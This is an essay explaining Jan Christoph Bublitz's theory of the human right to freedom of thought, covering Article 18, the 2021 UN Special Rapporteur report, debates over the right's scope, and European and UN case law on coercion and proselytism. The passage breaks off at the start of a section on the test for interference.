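# Jan Christoph Bublitz's theory of the human right to freedom of thought

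## Article 18, its neglect, and the 2021 UN report

Jan Christoph Bublitz is a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg who studies how the law protects the mind. In *Freedom of Thought as an International Human Right* (2021), a chapter in a Palgrave Macmillan volume, he argues that almost nobody applies the human right to freedom of thought, although almost everyone praises it. He sets out elements of a theory that would let courts and lawmakers apply it.

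The right goes back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Under Article 18, everyone "has the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". This includes "freedom to change his religion or belief" and freedom to manifest a religion or belief "in teaching, practice, worship and observance", alone or with others, in public or in private.

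The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966 is a treaty, unlike the Declaration, so its own Article 18 binds the states that have joined it. Paragraph 1 repeats the Declaration's opening formula almost word for word, but replaces the freedom to "change" one's religion with the freedom "to have or to adopt a religion or belief of his choice". It then protects the freedom to manifest religion or belief in much the same terms as the Declaration. Paragraph 2 is new and prohibits "coercion which would impair" the freedom to choose a religion or belief. Paragraph 3 permits limits only on the "freedom to manifest one's religion or beliefs". Any such limit must have a basis in law and be necessary to protect public safety, public order, health, morals, or other people's fundamental rights and freedoms.

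Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which the European Court of Human Rights applies, closely follows the Declaration. Other regional treaties depart from it. The African Charter of 1981 protects conscience and religion but does not mention thought, while the Arab Charter of 2004 mentions thought but lets the law restrict it. Bublitz proposes to treat freedom of thought as the same right in all the instruments, so that courts do not develop incompatible versions. The difference in wording still raises two questions. The first is whether the Declaration, which has no paragraph on coercion, tolerates coercion. If there is just one right, it cannot. The second is whether the Covenant, by naming only coercion, allows every other way of interfering with thought. This question is harder and matters much more, because a hidden drug or a subliminal image can change a person's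 mind without any threat.

### The inner and the outer side

Lawyers divide Article 18 into an inner and an outer side. The inner side, or *forum internum*, covers having, forming and dropping thoughts and beliefs without expressing them. The term began as a religious metaphor for the space in which a believer speaks with God, and for the "inner court" of conscience. The outer side, or *forum externum*, covers acts that manifest a religion or belief, such as worship or a conscientious objector's refusal to serve in the army. These acts enjoy a privilege that the same behaviour would lack without its religious or conscientious grounds. Bublitz points out that thought, conscience and religion all have an inner side, but on the outer side Article 18 mentions only religion and belief. Article 19 separately protects the expression of thoughts.

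Only the inner side is absolute, which means that no competing interest can justify infringing it. Lawyers infer this from paragraph 3, which permits limits only on manifestations. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, drew the same conclusion in *General Comment No. 22* (1993), its guidance on Article 18. The Committee wrote that Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought, and that this freedom extends to thoughts "on all matters".

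Article 18 is also non-derogable. Article 4 ICCPR lets a state temporarily suspend many of its obligations when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but Article 4(2) does not allow this for Article 18, as the Committee affirmed in General Comment No. 29 (2001). A non-derogable right can still be limited. Non-derogability covers all of Article 18, including worship, yet a state may restrict worship, whether or not there is an emergency, if it meets the conditions of paragraph 3. A state can neither suspend nor limit freedom of thought.

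Guarantees this strong are rare in human rights law. The traditional argument for this one is that the law exists to regulate social life, and what goes on inside a person's head is not directly part of social life. Bublitz thinks a right that takes priority over virtually everything else needs a well-grounded justification. He has since lectured in defence of the right's absoluteness, as Nasseri recounts in *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*.

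### A dead letter

Bublitz finds it hard to name a single international case in which freedom of thought was the decisive issue. Almost all litigation under Article 18 ICCPR concerns the outer side of religion and conscience. The few cases on the inner side mostly deal with acts that states force on people, such as military service for conscientious objectors, and it is controversial how, if at all, such acts affect the inner side. He concludes that, apart from a few exceptions, the right is "largely a dead letter". Scholars have also done little to define it. In his commentary on the Covenant, for example, Manfred Nowak describes a right to develop thoughts "free from impermissible external influence", but he does not specify which influences are impermissible, which a judge would need to know.

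Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, found much the same in *Freedom of thought* (2021), his report to the General Assembly. More than 100 national constitutions recognise the right to freedom of thought, but the Human Rights Committee had, with one possible exception, never considered it when complainants alleged a violation. In two cases, the Committee found a violation of freedom of expression and then thought it unnecessary to examine freedom of thought.

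*The right to freedom of thought* (O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) offers two explanations for the neglect. Lawyers may have seen the right as merely symbolic, since nobody can observe a thought, which makes violations hard to detect. Or they may have felt that other rights, above all expression and privacy, already gave enough protection. The Committee's two decisions fit the second explanation well. But expression and privacy protect thought less strongly because they are qualified rights, which a state may restrict for good enough reasons, so a complainant who loses on those grounds might have won on freedom of thought.

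Bublitz suspects that courts hold back because the meaning of the right is too ambiguous. He does not think that they lack occasions. Marketing and whole branches of psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience look for ways to change how people think, and human rights law, which recognises the dangers of "brainwashing" and "indoctrination", has little to offer on the milder influences that people meet every day. Turning Article 18 into what he calls a living right, one that courts actually apply, therefore takes a theory. Such a theory would have to explain five things:

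1. what freedom of thought means, and the scope of the right;
2. its structure, with an inner and an outer side;
3. the absolute protection of the inner side;
4. coercion, and what else might count as an interference;
5. how thought relates to conscience, religion and opinion.

Bublitz distinguishes the legal right to freedom of thought from a political ideal of the same name. The ideal is a society in which free thinking flourishes, with open debate, a free press and tolerance of dissent. The European Union has this ideal in mind when it awards its Sakharov Prize for Freedom of Thought to human rights activists. A state that commits itself to the ideal may take on political and moral obligations, but individuals cannot enforce those in court. Bublitz writes that most Western states can fairly claim to embrace the ideal but may still regularly violate the right. The distinction also weakens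 some claims made by the right's recent supporters. He accepts that some online advertising and some misuse of personal data may violate freedom of thought, but he expects that much of it falls short of a human rights violation and that ordinary legislation would deal with it better.

### What Shaheed proposed

Shaheed's report (A/76/380, dated 5 October 2021) was the first substantive treatment of freedom of thought at the UN since 1948, as O'Callaghan and colleagues note. Shaheed wrote it as a Special Rapporteur, an independent expert whose findings do not bind states. To prepare it, he held seven online round tables and 11 bilateral meetings. He also asked for written submissions and received 68, from 35 civil society organisations, 14 individuals, 12 states, four multilateral organisations and three national human rights and equality bodies. Much of the text relays what these "stakeholders"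 contend, and telling their views from his takes some care.

Shaheed lists four "possible attributes" of the right. The first is freedom from being forced to reveal one's thoughts. He takes this from General Comment No. 22 and infers that mental privacy belongs to the core of the right, perhaps along with a right to remain silent. The second is freedom from punishment for one's thoughts, including desires, fantasies and intentions never acted on. Punishing someone for a thought they are wrongly believed to have also violates the right. The third is freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. The fourth is an enabling environment, which might include access to information and education.

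The enabling environment is the weakest of the four attributes. Shaheed acknowledges that it is uncertain what a duty to provide one would entail, and he records a warning that governments could use it to justify propaganda and re-education. It also fits poorly with Bublitz's distinction, because it brings part of the political ideal into the legal right. The other three attributes have counterparts among the seven protections in Bublitz's theory.

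Shaheed distinguishes three ways of altering thoughts, namely coercion, modification and manipulation. Coercion works through force or threats. International law has no single definition of it, but the Human Rights Committee has counted as coercion threats of violence or criminal penalties and restrictions on access to education, medical care or employment. The drafters of the Covenant did not want the word to cover moral or intellectual persuasion. Article 18(2) forbids coercion only with regard to religion or belief, but some scholars extend the ban to thought, arguing that people arrive at their beliefs by thinking.

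Modification means changing thoughts by acting directly on the brain's chemistry or function, and it may violate the right if the person has not given free and informed consent. It can happen without a threat and without the victim noticing. Shaheed's examples include deep brain stimulation, which doctors use as a treatment, and forcibly giving people psychoactive drugs.

Manipulation, by contrast, goes through a person's psychological processes and takes control of them. Shaheed suggests assessing it case by case, using four main factors: whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the intended influence, whether the influencer exploited an imbalance of power, and whether there was harm. Commentators disagree about harm. Some use it to distinguish manipulation from permissible influence, while others regard it only as an aggravating factor. The weight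 of each factor may also depend on the setting. An imbalance of power might matter more when a company filters what children see online, and harm might matter more between parent and child. The four factors make a sensible checklist but a loose test, because there is no threshold and two judges could apply them to the same advertising campaign and reach opposite conclusions.

The pages on technology first discuss systems that infer thoughts from data. These systems do not read minds, and the scientific basis of some of them is disputed, but Shaheed is concerned that an authority can punish people for inferred thoughts whether or not the inference is sound. He also cites five experiments in the United States and India in which the order of search results shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. The experiments are evidence of a large influence, but they do not settle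 the legal question of whether that influence was impermissible.

Shaheed cites a neurotechnology study that used brain scans to identify suicidal thoughts with up to 91 per cent accuracy. An Indian court had already accepted a form of neuroimaging as evidence that a murder defendant lied about their memories, and imposed a life sentence. Shaheed adds that in 2021 the technology was far less accurate outside the laboratory and reportedly could not detect thoughts that researchers had not defined in advance. The experts he consulted broadly agreed that the law was unprepared. They also warned against banning every alteration of thought, since this might prohibit legitimate persuasion and medical innovation.

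Shaheed does not define thought or decide whether it includes emotions. He also does not decide whether a diary or a search history can be part of a person's thinking, though he remarks that absolute protection for such things would cause complications in the justice system. He leaves the point at which persuasion becomes coercion to be decided case by case. He presents the report as a contribution to a continuing conversation and encourages the UN human rights system to clarify the right further, "including by adopting a general comment".

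The first official discussion of the report focused on religion rather than freedom of thought. Shaheed presented the report to the General Assembly's Third Committee on 19 October 2021, and the delegates whose remarks appear at any length in the UN Press summary, *Third Committee Experts Caution that Abuse of Technology Threatens Free Thought*, spoke about persecuted minorities, apostasy laws, church property in Ukraine and the hijab.

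The Human Rights Committee has not taken up the suggestion either. Its last general comment before the report, No. 37 (2020), concerns peaceful assembly. It chose freedom of association for the next one, and UN Geneva (2026) reported in March that the members had completed a first reading of the draft. In November, Marquez (2026) announced that the Committee had adopted it as General Comment No. 38. Five years after Shaheed's request, the Committee's guidance on Article 18 is still its 1993 general comment.

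### Bublitz's part, and his reply

Bublitz was among those who sent Shaheed a submission, and five footnotes in the report cite it, sometimes alongside other sources. Shaheed cites it for the drafters' view that freedom of thought reaches beyond religion (note 5), for thought as an individual process or product (note 17), for the idea that thinking can extend to objects outside the head (note 30) and for the reading of "coercion" that includes coercive alteration of thought (note 56). He cites it again in the best-known line of the conclusions, which quotes a description of freedom of thought as "the only human right without any real application" (note 199). Shaheed also drew on Bublitz's earlier articles, including one on crimes against minds.

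Bublitz finished his 2021 chapter before the report appeared. In a footnote, he notes only that the Rapporteur will address the right for the first time that year. In the preface to the volume, he and his co-editor, Marc Jonathan Blitz, mention the report's publication. He was scheduled to appear on a panel with Shaheed two days after the report was presented in the Third Committee, according to the announcement by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, *Freedom of Thought* (2021).

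Bublitz replied in detail in 2022 in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, written with Sjors Ligthart, Thomas Douglas, Lisa Forsberg and Gerben Meynen. They largely accept Shaheed's outline. They call his division into coercion, modification and manipulation a "helpful first approximation" and welcome its implication that coercion is not the only way to infringe the right. Shaheed sets out at length how neuroscientists, psychologists and linguists disagree about the meaning of thought. Bublitz and his co-authors argue that lawmakers should not wait for a consensus. They think lawmakers should stipulate a legal meaning, as they have done for intent or torture, and turn to science for evidence of what a given intervention does to the mind.

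Ligthart and colleagues are more critical of including mental privacy in freedom of thought. Article 17 of the ICCPR already protects privacy, but only as a qualified right. Witnesses ordinarily have to tell a court what they know about a crime, and that duty would have to be abolished if every forced disclosure of a mental state infringed an absolute right. Ligthart and colleagues accept that some mental contents, such as political opinions, may deserve absolute secrecy, but they want a compelling justification for extending freedom of thought to all mental privacy.

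A similar overlap arises with the right to mental integrity, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees and which typically allows exceptions. Several of Shaheed's examples, including non-consensual medication and conversion practices, would plausibly infringe that right too, so someone has to decide which cases get the absolute protection of freedom of thought. The authors suggest considering how significant the affected mental state is (a political preference versus a choice of socks, for example), whether the person could have avoided the interference, and how large and long-lasting the change is.

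They press hardest on psychiatry. If thought is defined broadly and protected absolutely, all compulsory treatment becomes unlawful, though as far as they know every country practises it. They believe the right is consistent with some non-consensual treatment, and they claim that Shaheed agrees. That is a generous reading of his report. Shaheed attributes the idea that treatment can "restore" freedom of thought to one individual in a consultation, and the Committee guidance he cites in favour of forced treatment as a last resort comes from a general comment on a different right, liberty and security of person. But the conflict between a broad scope and absolute protection is real, and Shaheed does not resolve it.

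## Deciding what the right protects

A judge applying freedom of thought first has to decide whether Article 18 covers the mental state or activity at issue. International law does not define "thought", and the drafting records do not explain it. Shaheed relays a claim that the drafters left the term vague on purpose so that its meaning could evolve with science.

The word "thought" could refer to the faculty of reason, the activity of thinking, the content of a passing mental state or the whole of a person's subjective experience. Bublitz argues that the right protects both thoughts, which he treats as mental states, and thinking, which he treats as an activity. Thoughts are, roughly, mental representations. Many have content that could be put into a sentence, but mental images also count. Thinking ranges from following a logical argument to free association and artistic imagination. The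 right also protects the mental capacities and brain mechanisms that make thinking possible, so a drug that leaves someone unable to concentrate could violate it even if the drug does not plant or remove any particular idea. The right covers beliefs too, including those a person holds but is not currently thinking about.

Bublitz excludes emotions from what the right protects. He accepts that psychologists no longer oppose emotion to reason, because emotions contribute to rational decisions, but he still regards emotions and thoughts as different. Including emotions would create a freedom of emotion, which is a significantly different right. Tampering with emotions comes within the right only when it affects a person's thoughts or thinking. Giving a voter a pill that causes anxiety, for instance, would come within it if the anxiety changed what the voter believed about a candidate. Shaheed,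 citing Spinoza, reports the view that emotions are an integral part of thinking because they incline the mind towards one thought rather than another. If that view is correct, most serious tampering with emotions will also affect thought, and only a purely emotional change, such as dulling someone's grief without altering what they think, would fall outside the right.

Bublitz places desires and value judgments under freedom of opinion, in Article 19(1) ICCPR, rather than under freedom of thought. This choice makes little difference, because a mental state gets the same level of protection under either right. Ligthart and colleagues point out that, according to the Human Rights Committee, freedom of opinion also "permits no exception or restriction".

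Bublitz does not take the word "freedom" to limit Article 18 to thoughts that are voluntary or rational. If "free" meant voluntary, the right would exclude a large share of people's thoughts, which come and go unbidden, even though people most need protection where they lack control. Reading it as "rational", as the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the freethinkers did, would exclude artistic and associative thinking. Bublitz keeps the rational ideal as a central element of the right, mainly for judging what interferes with a belief, but not as a limit on its scope.

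### Thought and belief

Article 18 protects "belief" as well as "thought", which creates what Bublitz calls the thought-belief inconsistency. In ordinary language, to believe something is to take it to be true, so every belief is a thought, including the belief that it will rain this afternoon. The Human Rights Committee says freedom of thought extends to "all matters", which would include the rain. But lawyers usually give "belief" in articles like this one a narrower meaning, closer to "conviction", the word in the French text of the Declaration. In *Eweida v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights required "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A belief about the afternoon's weather does not reach that level, so it qualifies for protection as a thought but not as a belief.

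One solution is to treat belief as a special case with its own, stricter rule. The right would then cover thoughts on all matters unless they were beliefs, which is odd, because beliefs are among the most important thoughts people have. Another solution is to limit the whole right to convictions. Bublitz objects that "thought" would then add little to "conscience". The wording also counts against this reading, because Article 18 says that the right "includes" certain freedoms concerning belief, so belief is only an example of what the right covers. And the Declaration is meant to be understandable to ordinary people, who do not use "thought" to mean "conviction".

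Bublitz proposes reading the terms widely for the inner side and narrowly for the outer side. Courts adopted the narrow reading because exempting someone from a general duty such as military service on the basis of a belief burdens others, so the law has to reserve exemptions for serious beliefs. Merely holding a belief does not exempt a person from anything or directly burden anyone else. On this reading, the Committee and the Court do not contradict each other, because the Committee's "all matters" describes the inner side and the Court's threshold applies to the outer side.

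In *Salonen v. Finland* (1997), a Finnish register office refused to let parents name their daughter Ainut Vain Marjaana, "The One and Only Marjaana", because the form of the name did not comply with Finnish practice. The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the refusal. The parents complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications to the European Court, that this violated their freedom of thought under Article 9 ECHR, among other rights. The Commission considered the concept of thought so comprehensive that their wish "can be deemed as a thought". However, it decided that the wish was not also a manifestation of a belief in practice, because the name did not express "some coherent view on fundamental problems". The parents were free to use the name at home, and the Commission declared the application inadmissible.

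Bublitz's reading would give this result, but *Salonen* is weak authority for it. Benziger (2024), in *The Right to Freedom of Thought under the European Convention*, found no other decision that settles what falls under "thought" in Article 9, and no later ruling that supports this one. The European Commission of Human Rights also did not separate thought from belief as clearly as Bublitz does. It asked whether the wish might fall under freedom of thought and "therefore be seen as a belief". Bublitz seems to have become less convinced by the decision. In 2021 he cited it in favour of a wide understanding of thought, but according to Ligthart (2025), in *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, his later work gives it as an example of a reading that looks too broad.

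### Seven protections

Bublitz sets out seven protections for anything that falls within this scope. He starts from the legal concept of a liberty, which is the absence of a duty. Freedom of thought gives people the liberty both to think something and not to think it, so they have no duty either way. Nobody else, including the state, therefore has a legal claim over what or how a person thinks, and the state cannot impose cognitive duties.

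If people have no duties to think or not to think something, a ban on thought crimes follows, because punishment presupposes that the offender breached a duty. Bublitz arrives at a Roman maxim recorded in Justinian's *Digest*, *cogitationis poenam nemo patitur* ("no one suffers punishment for a thought"). The argument works, but only for punishment. An employer who dismisses someone over their thoughts need not claim that they broke a legal duty, and Bublitz leaves open whether Article 18 forbids such sanctions.

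A bare liberty also does not stop people from changing someone's thoughts by other means. Someone who slips a drug into a colleague's drink does not claim that the colleague had a duty to think differently. Bublitz therefore adds claims against interference and several supporting elements. The full list, with an example of each, is:

1. No cognitive duties. A state may not order its citizens to believe an official doctrine, although it may run an information campaign to persuade them.
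2. No punishment for thought. Someone who fantasises about a robbery and does nothing about it commits no crime.
3. No interference with thought. Nobody may secretly give another person a drug that disrupts their thinking.
4. No forced revelation. The police may not use brain imaging to learn a suspect's unexpressed thoughts unless the suspect agrees.
5. A power to waive the protection. A patient can consent to therapy that is meant to change how they think.
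6. Promotion of preconditions. States should, and perhaps must, support education and access to information, because people form new beliefs against the background of what they already know.
7. Protection against third parties. A legislature may have to regulate targeted advertising on social media.

Shaheed's freedoms from disclosure, punishment and impermissible alteration correspond to the bans on forced revelation, punishment and interference. His enabling environment corresponds to the promotion of preconditions. He does not list the ban on cognitive duties, the power to waive or protection against third parties as separate attributes.

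Some of these protections are narrower than they first appear. The law requires people to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and it may punish a careless driver for not thinking. Bublitz classes this as a duty about behaviour because, although driving safely takes thought, the authorities enforce the duty by acting on the driver's conduct rather than the driver's mind. He admits that the line between regulating behaviour and interfering with thought needs finer distinctions than he draws, and that a witness's duty to remember may interfere with thought.

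The power to waive is also limited. Many employees sign contracts to do mental work, but if they fail to do it, the employer can only claim damages and cannot enforce the contract by interfering with their thoughts. The promotion of preconditions is the least certain item on the list, because states' duty to take positive steps is well established under the ECHR but less so under the ICCPR and the Declaration.

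The ban on forced revelation applies to unexpressed thoughts. People constantly infer what others think from how they behave, and Bublitz sees no way to prohibit that. He generally leaves written thoughts to ordinary privacy and data protection law.

### Notebooks and the extended mind

Leaving written thoughts to privacy law assumes that a notebook is outside the mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this assumption in 1998 with the extended mind thesis, which holds that thinking can also take place outside the skull and that a piece of paper or a calculator can become part of a person's mind. If the law adopted this thesis, searching a diary might be a form of mind-reading, and the absolute protection of thought might cover the diary.

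Bublitz rejects the extended mind thesis as a guide to the scope of Article 18, but he does not try to refute it as philosophy. He argues that lawmakers may draw lines for their own purposes, wherever the mind's true boundary lies, and that two of their existing lines are incompatible with the thesis. The law distinguishes persons from objects, but a notebook that was part of someone's mind would be part of the person. Article 18 also distinguishes an inner from an outer side, and this distinction would lose its basis if the mind extended into the world.

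Yet he thinks the law can learn from the thesis, because tools that help people think are conditions of thinking even if they are not part of the mind. People can do far harder sums on paper than in their heads, and they need similar help to put their thoughts in order or write a long text. Taking such tools away could therefore interfere with freedom of thought, and a state might have to give prisoners pen and paper. Bublitz would extend similar protection to meditation and to medicines for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. He even allows that the privacy protection given to thoughts might cover what someone writes with these tools, although writing expresses thought.

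Bublitz says that this part of the right can be strong but not absolute, because using a tool is an act in the outside world. That is sensible for prisons, where a guard may have good reason to confiscate a sharp pencil. But Article 18(3) ICCPR only allows limits on manifesting a religion or belief, so it gives no ground for limiting a prisoner's use of a pencil to do sums. Bublitz does not name the clause under which a state could restrict the use of a tool.

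*What Is Thought and What Makes It Free?* (2025), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, takes the opposite position. It defends absolute protection for some "extended thought", such as keeping a diary or searching the internet, when people use it to govern themselves. It proposes the same protection for thinking aloud with others in search of the truth. These conditions limit the proposal but would be hard to apply. A court would often have to read a diary to find out whether its owner kept it for self-government, which would defeat the protection. Shaheed adds that the right to privacy already gives such material qualified protection. Bublitz's position is easier to administer, but it offers less to people with dementia, some of whom, Shaheed notes, use a smartphone as a substitute for memory.

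### The Moderate view

The most developed challenge to this wide scope comes from Bublitz's co-author Sjors Ligthart, a legal scholar at Utrecht and Tilburg. Ligthart defends what he calls the Moderate view, that the right primarily covers thoughts with a major impact on a person's way of living. It would usually cover political and philosophical ideas, but generally not a preference for tea over coffee. Ligthart and colleagues mention two scholars who had already read "thought" narrowly. Karl Josef Partsch confined it to political and social thought, and Malcolm Evans equated it with conscience and warned that a broad, absolute right might outlaw advertising.

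Bublitz defends the opposing "Robust-scope view" in *What is Thought?*, a chapter in *The Law and Ethics of Freedom of Thought, Volume 2* (Bublitz and Blitz, 2026). Ligthart's reply in the same volume quotes Bublitz's main objections.

#### The drafting history

The early drafts of the Declaration's Article 18 protected only religion and conscience. Ligthart argues that the drafters added "thought" so that the article would also protect philosophical, political and scientific views. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows treaty interpreters to consult drafting records when the ordinary meaning of a term is ambiguous, and Bublitz agrees that the ordinary meaning of "thought" is hard to determine. But he replies that Ligthart's argument works only if the drafters meant their examples to be exhaustive, and that there is no evidence they did. The drafters also spoke repeatedly of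 the "inner man", which sounds broader. Under political and time pressure, they agreed on a framework and left the details to later interpreters.

Ligthart largely concedes the point, accepting that the examples were probably not exhaustive, but says that they still "give some direction". They show the minimum that the right must cover, but the Moderate view depends on the right excluding some things, which a minimum cannot establish.

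Other parts of the record support Bublitz. Charles Malik, the Lebanese philosopher and diplomat who pressed to include thought, wanted to protect the faculties that enable people "to perceive the truth, to choose freely and to exist", according to Shaheed's account of the debates. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, who proposed copying the Declaration's wording into the European Convention, wanted to protect people from interrogation methods that rob a suspect of "control of his intellectual faculties", in words quoted by Benziger. Such methods are equally objectionable whether the police ask about a suspect's politics or a stolen bicycle. Both men were concerned with the ability to think, and a test based on the importance of a thought's content does not capture that concern.

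Even so, the records do not prove the Robust-scope view. Bublitz examined them in *'The Mind and Conscience Are the Person's Most Sacred Possessions'* (2025), a chapter in the same Cambridge handbook, and found only a few relevant remarks on the right. He drew ten findings from them and identified questions the drafters had left unresolved. In the lecture that Nasseri describes, he again said that the drafters never fully defined the right's scope.

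#### The European case law

Ligthart's argument from case law is stronger. He begins with decisions that connect Article 9 ECHR to politics and ideology, including one from 2007 in which the European Court called an intention to vote for a party "essentially a thought". He admits these decisions settle little. His main evidence is a sentence that the Court has repeated in recent years, including in its Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases. In *İzzettin Doğan v. Turkey* (2016), for example, the Court said that "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion denotes only those views" that meet the threshold it had stated in *Eweida*.

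Bublitz calls this the strongest support for the Moderate view but finds it inconclusive. He argues that most if not all of the cases concern the outer side, and that the reason for being strict there does not apply to unexpressed thoughts.

Ligthart replies that this is incompatible with the Court's wording. Since the expression of thoughts comes under Article 10, "thought" in Article 9 can only mean inner thought, so a threshold for "freedom of thought" must apply to inner thought. The Court also used the opening words of Article 9, which lawyers generally take to include the inner side. Ligthart says that if the Court had meant only the outer side, it would have referred to the freedom to manifest one's religion or beliefs.

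Ligthart is right about the wording. Bublitz can explain why the Court should have confined its threshold to the outer side, but the Court's sentence contains no such limit. His claim that the wide-inside, narrow-outside reading reconciles the Committee with the Court is therefore too optimistic, at least for the Court's current formula. The wording also makes it harder to defend his proposal to treat freedom of thought as one right across all treaties, since the Committee's "all matters" conflicts with the Court's "only those views". *Salonen* does not help him much, because a single admissibility decision from 1997 carries far less weight than repeated statements by the Grand Chamber.

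The sentence is weak evidence of how the Court would decide a case about inner thought, because it is a general formula that judges repeat while deciding other questions. Ligthart himself notes that the Court has never applied the threshold in a case about inner thought and has hardly explained its terms. He also separates what the law is from what it should be, and grants that there could be good reasons to protect the inner side more broadly.

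Benziger finds it "unthinkable" to set specific requirements for thought, because the right is supposed to keep a space for a person's inner life free from outside judgement. The threshold's requirements of cogency and cohesion also suit finished views better than the process of reaching them. Someone who is beginning to doubt their religion may have no coherent position, yet the inner side of the right is supposed to protect the forming and dropping of beliefs. A strict test would leave this person unprotected until they had made up their mind.

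Ligthart has the better reading of what the European Court has said, but Bublitz better explains what the right is for. Their views are closer in practice than their labels suggest. As Ligthart quotes him, Bublitz concedes that the "de facto state of law" limits freedom of thought to important philosophical or similar beliefs, and that an absolute right may need a "restrictive, narrow construction". Bublitz would narrow the right by asking how serious the interference is, with the importance of the thought as one factor. The two views still differ when someone uses drastic means to change a trivial thought. If an experimenter used brain stimulation, without consent, to make a person misremember what they had for breakfast, the case would probably end at the first step under the Moderate view, while Bublitz would go on to examine what the experimenter did.

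## Deciding whether an influence interferes with thought

A judge who accepts that Article 18 covers a thought then has to decide whether someone has interfered with it. This is hard because people change each other's minds all the time. Bublitz calls any act that changes someone's mind an intervention, and reserves "interference" for interventions that the right forbids. Counting every intervention as an interference could make speaking to a stranger in the street a human rights violation, while counting only brainwashing and re-education camps would leave people unprotected from subtler manipulation.

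With most rights, a court can define interference broadly because it can later decide that an interference was justified. For example, it may find that a newspaper interfered with a politician's privacy but that the public interest justified the story. Interference with an absolute right, such as freedom of thought, cannot be justified, so every interference is a violation. A court can therefore consider reasons in favor of the person who did the influencing, such as their own right to free speech, only when deciding whether there was an interference. Bublitz admits that including such reasons in the definition of interference is "methodologically questionable" but thinks the alternative would lead to absurd results.

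### Why coercion is too narrow

Article 18(2) ICCPR prohibits coercion, but the right to freedom of thought would prohibit very little if coercion were the only forbidden means. Force and threats work on actions, and people cannot believe things at will (a view philosophers call doxastic involuntarism). Bublitz's example is that nobody can come to believe that the Earth is flat, even at gunpoint. Beliefs respond to evidence and to a person's other beliefs, mostly without conscious effort. People have some indirect control, since they can choose which evidence to look at or encourage a doubt, but they cannot choose what they will end up believing.

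Bublitz concludes that Article 18(2) exists to protect beliefs and names coercion only as an example. The drafting history supports him. The paragraph was a compromise with mainly Muslim countries worried about missionaries, and its supporters meant it to spell out what the Declaration already implied. It would be strange for a clause added to strengthen protection against undue conversion to permit every method short of a threat. In General Comment No. 22, the Human Rights Committee also extends the ban to policies with "the same intention or effect" as coercion, and Shaheed's UN report treats coercion as one of three forms of interference. Bublitz notes that Paul Taylor, who wrote a commentary on the Covenant, may disagree, because Taylor criticises European decisions on proselytism for penalising non-coercive conduct.

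### Kang, Kokkinakis and Larissis

The facts of *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea*, which the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 2003, come closest to an attempt to coerce belief. Kang had distributed pamphlets against South Korea's military government and illegally visited North Korea. In 1986 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for espionage and other offences, relying on confessions that he said the security service had obtained by torture. The prison authorities classified him as a communist, which he denied being, and he spent 13 years in solitary confinement. Under an "ideology conversion system", prisoners could get better treatment and a chance of parole by changing their political opinions. The Committee called the system coercive and found violations of Articles 18(1) and 19(1), in conjunction with Article 26's ban on discrimination.

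Bublitz asks how such an offer affects the inner side of the right, since a prisoner can renounce communism aloud and remain a communist. He answers that the offer tempts the prisoner to change the belief itself. People cannot change their beliefs at will, but years of isolation leave psychological needs unmet, and the pressure to satisfy them can shift beliefs without the person noticing. Renouncing communism may be sensible for a prisoner who wants to go home, but the wish to go home is not evidence that communism is wrong. Bublitz therefore sees the interference as exploiting a weakness, which is closer to manipulation than to classic coercion.

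This is a plausible account of what was wrong with the system, but the UN Human Rights Committee gave a different one. It wrote that the system "restricts freedom of expression and of manifestation of belief", and that South Korea had failed to justify it as necessary for a permitted purpose. Lawyers apply that test to the outer side. The inner side is protected absolutely, so if the Committee had been applying that protection, it would have had no reason to mention justification. This passage, which Bublitz does not discuss, makes *Kang* weaker authority for his theory than his chapter suggests.

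The two European cases concern religious persuasion. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1993, the applicant was a Jehovah's Witness whom the Greek authorities had arrested more than sixty times for proselytism. In 1986 he and his wife called on Georgia Kyriakaki in Crete and talked to her about religion for ten or fifteen minutes. Her husband, the cantor at an Orthodox church, told the police. Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine a person's religious beliefs by inducements, fraud or exploiting their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". An appeal court sentenced Kokkinakis to three months in prison, which it converted into a fine, although Mrs Kyriakaki testified that the discussion had not influenced her beliefs.

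The Court distinguished bearing Christian witness from improper proselytism, which may involve offering material or social advantages, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, or even violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had repeated the statute's wording without showing what Kokkinakis had done wrong, so his conviction violated Article 9 ECHR.

*Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned three Pentecostal air force officers who had tried to convert airmen of lower rank. Two of them raised religion with one airman about 80 times between them. The Court found no evidence of threats or inducements, and allowed that the officers might not have applied pressure consciously. It still accepted their convictions for trying to convert the airmen, because a subordinate finds it hard to rebuff a superior or walk away from a conversation.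 But it found that Greece had violated the rights of two of the officers by convicting them for preaching to civilians. One of the civilians, Anastassia Zounara, was distressed because her marriage was breaking down. According to her statement, the officers told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. The Court did not think she needed special protection, and noted that she had been able to break off contact.

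Bublitz discusses only the airmen. He concludes from the two cases that influence can be improper without being coercive, and that much depends on the setting. The Court's finding on the civilians supports his point about setting, since it considered it "of decisive significance" that they were not under the same kind of pressure as the airmen. The finding fits less well with his idea that exploiting psychological needs is an interference, because Mrs Zounara seems to have been in need. He could reply that different standards may apply to religious persuasion. He thinks, for instance, that it is presumably impermissible to win votes or sell products by talking to people about death, even if a missionary may do so.

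The cases are also limited as authority for a more basic reason, which is that the complainants in both were the people doing the persuading. The Court was therefore deciding when a state may punish persuasion, and it weighed the persuaders' freedom against the protection of others. A state may be allowed to restrict a conversation even if it violates no one's absolute right. The judgments give Bublitz a useful list of suspicious methods, but they do not establish that those methods violate freedom of thought.

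### The test

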